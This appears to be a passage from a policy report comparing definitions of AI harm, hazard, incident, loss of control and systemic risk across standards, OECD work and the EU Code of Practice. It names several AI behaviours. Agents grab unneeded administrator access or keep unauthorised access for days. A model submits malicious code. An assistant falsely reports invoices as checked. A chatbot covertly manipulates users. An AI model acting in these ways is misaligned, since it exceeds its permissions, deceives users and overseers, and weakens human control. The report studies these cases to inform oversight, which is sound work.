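Koopman and Widen would include losses in the definition of safety. They define a loss as any adverse outcome, including "negative societal externalities". Risk is the probability of a loss or *pattern* of losses, combined with how much its consequences matter to stakeholders. A system is acceptable if it meets all its safety constraints, and the developer has to show this in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

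Their proposal responds to the arrival of robotaxis in San Francisco, where the fire department reported 74 cases of the cars interfering with its work. A car that stops in the road because its software can't handle a situation has avoided a crash, but it may be blocking a fire engine. None of the incidents definitively led to an injury, so engineers using a definition based on injury would have little to record.

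The emphasis on patterns matters when a total doesn't show who is affected. Koopman and Widen imagine automation that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. In a city with 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, the total would fall to 50, of which 40 would be pedestrians. Measured by total deaths, the roads would be twice as safe, but a constraint that automation must not increase the danger to pedestrians would rule the system out.

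Constraints also address manipulation better than definitions based on harm do. A standard could prohibit the budgeting chatbot from arguing for its operator's political interests unless users can see that it is doing so. A committee could agree on this without deciding whether a cap on interest rates is a good idea, or whether the retired bus driver is worse off for opposing it.

Koopman and Widen argue against the simpler option of keeping the old definitions and interpreting them more broadly. They say that companies whose main aim is compliance have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation, and that a standard's wording should make its intended meaning explicit. The long uncertainty over the word "physical" in Guide 51 supports their argument. A weakness of their own definitions is that stakeholders can keep adding constraints after a product is on sale, whereas a certification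 body needs a fixed list when it signs the certificate.

### Impacts on individuals and society

SC 42 published its own guidance on impacts, ISO/IEC 42005, in 2025. It explains how to carry out and document the kind of impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. The assessment covers benefits as well as harms, and foreseeable uses as well as intended ones.

Such an assessment would probably reveal the travel insurer's false refusals, because it starts with the people affected rather than the company's objectives. But ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, and it lets the company decide how serious an impact must be to require action. The insurer could record that customers lose €3 million a year, note the benefit of shorter queues, and keep the assistant, though a regulator or court would at least find a written record of the decision.

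The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has gone further in listing what counts. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an *AI incident* as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
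- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Their notes resolve several cases that are unclear under Guide 51. Financial harm counts as harm to property, so the insurer's customers and the teacher who overpaid €400 for her loan both count as harmed. Disinformation comes under fundamental rights. Harm to democratic processes counts as disruption of infrastructure in countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure, and as harm to communities elsewhere. The bus driver is still a borderline case, because everything the chatbot told him about interest rates may have been true.

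An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, and Perset and Aranda explicitly include near misses. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project, and the maintainer rejected it. That was an AI hazard even if the code could only have stolen passwords. An agent's second administrator account would also be a hazard if it could plausibly lead to something like a hospital losing its network. But a false report that could not plausibly lead to any of the listed harms is neither an incident nor a hazard, so deception still does not count on its own.

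"Hazard" now has at least four meanings in documents that an AI developer might read. The last column applies each to the agent with the second account.

| Source | Meaning of "hazard" | The hazard in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Guide 51 | A potential source of harm | The agent |
| Schnitzer and colleagues | An underlying cause of a system's failure to work as intended | Training that rewarded the agent for gaining access |
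| Leveson and Thomas | A system state that leads to a loss in the worst case | The agent has access its task does not need |
| Perset and Aranda | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident | The agent creates the account |

The OECD's definitions are weakest on thresholds. They set no minimum size for an AI incident, so an assistant that wrote 2,000 false reports a day, each costing somebody €5, would cause 730,000 incidents a year. Perset and Aranda have a separate category of *serious* AI incidents, but they leave each jurisdiction to decide what is serious. The word "plausibly" is equally open to interpretation, since one official might think a stray account could plausibly bring down a national payment system and another might not.

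These definitions are meant for collecting reports, and a reporting system can be broad because it does not decide whether a company may sell a product. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, which officials can use to sort trivial reports from important ones. Perset and Aranda also accept that small incidents can add up to a serious one. A hidden charge of €2 a year for 10 million users could therefore qualify as a serious incident, although it would fall outside the European Commission's reading of Article 5.

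### Systemic risk and the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind most chatbots. Providers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce *systemic risk*, which the Act defines as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the series of companies that build on a model. Unlike the Act's general definition of risk, this one does not contain the word "harm".

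The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

Barrett and colleagues quote the Code's definition of loss of control, which refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code lists deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible causes. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised messages. Under the Code, providers should also consider a model's *propensities*, or tendencies, including any tendency to deceive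 people, seek power or collude with other models. Guide 51 does not prompt assessors to consider these tendencies.

A company that signs this chapter agrees to write a safety framework, evaluate its models for systemic risks, set criteria for which risks it will accept, and hold back a model that does not meet them. It must send the European Commission's AI Office reports on its models and on serious incidents. By August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

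The next table compares the OECD's definitions and the Code with STPA on three earlier examples.

| | STPA | OECD definitions | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant reports unchecked invoices as checked | Covered if a stakeholder names the loss | An incident if somebody loses money | Evidence of a tendency to deceive |
| A chatbot covertly changes a user's opinion | Covered if a stakeholder names the loss | Unclear | Covered only as part of a large campaign |
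| An agent creates a second administrator account | A hazard if loss of control is on the list | A hazard if an incident is plausible | Evidence of power-seeking |

The Code treats manipulation almost the opposite way from Article 5. Article 5 requires a significant effect on each individual, so it is more likely to cover the warehouse worker than the bus driver. The Code is concerned with scale, so a campaign that turned 60,000 voters against an interest-rate cap might well qualify, but one worker's ruinous loans would not. The Code's duties fall on the company that provides the underlying model, so the budgeting chatbot's operator would have none if it bought access to somebody else's model and wrote the hidden instructions itself.

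### Vague terms, closed lists and missing tests

Carlucci and colleagues argue that neither the Code nor SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, defines loss of control completely enough for consistent oversight. The definition in the International AI Safety Report, which Barrett and colleagues also quote, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". By that definition, OpenAI did not lose control in June, because it found and removed the agents' administrator access. Under the Code, the answer depends on whether a company can "reliably" direct agents that keep unauthorised access for nine days. Carlucci and colleagues add a time limit in their own definition, under which control depends on whether people can halt or reverse an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. This definition seems the most useful, because a company can measure how long it takes to respond.

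A list of named risks may also stop people from looking for others. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 tested only for known risks with known triggers, and just two tested for behaviour that nobody had foreseen. Only 72 stated which risks they left out. The Code partly addresses this problem by requiring signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. That duty is much harder to check, because an auditor cannot easily tell a thorough search that found nothing from a careless one.

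The most serious criticism of the Code is that it contains no requirement a laboratory could certify. It does not say how often a model may deceive its users, or how much unneeded access an agent may obtain. Each signatory sets its own criteria, much as providers of high-risk systems would under prEN 18228. A defender could reply that any fixed limit would be arbitrary because no reliable test for power-seeking exists yet, and that the AI Office can ask a company to justify its choices. That is reasonable for now, although the public mostly has to trust the office to ask for those justifications.

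Some useful requirements would not need a test of the model. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that auditors look at how much of an agent's activity the company monitors, how long it takes to act on an alert, and how many exceptions to its access rules it has allowed and for how long. They propose publishing summaries and giving the full figures only to an auditor, since the details could help an attacker. A committee could write limits on all of these into a standard today. These measures would show how quickly a company can respond to power-seeking, but they would help much less with deception, because alerts depend on accurate information to trigger them.

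### Standards to follow the Code, and the Seoul summit

Under the AI Act, the Code is a stopgap that providers can rely on until a harmonised standard replaces it. In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues reported that no risk-management standard for general-purpose AI existed anywhere. They cite several proposals for what one might contain, including the Guidelight AI Standards of May 2026, but call this work preliminary. They also mention IEC 63187, a technology-neutral standard in development that uses modern risk-management methods, but note that experts do not expect it to fully cover advanced general-purpose AI. The European drafts closest to completion, including prEN 18228, support the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which are separate from its rules on models.

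The international bodies had an opportunity to set a direction in December 2025, when ISO, IEC and the ITU held a summit on AI standards in Seoul. According to ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026), about 270 people from 49 countries took part. The three organisations issued a joint statement with four commitments:

- to build "socio-technical dimensions" into standards, because the effects of AI depend on how it interacts with people and society
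- to deepen the understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other
- to strengthen a broad community of people who develop and apply standards
- to work with governments and companies on training and other capacity-building

The first two could support a wider definition of harm. A committee that took the first seriously would struggle to explain why "physical injury" is enough for a document on AI. But the statement does not mention deception, manipulation or loss of control, and it sets no deadlines and names no standards to revise. ISO/IEC had confirmed Guide 51 unchanged less than five months before the statement.
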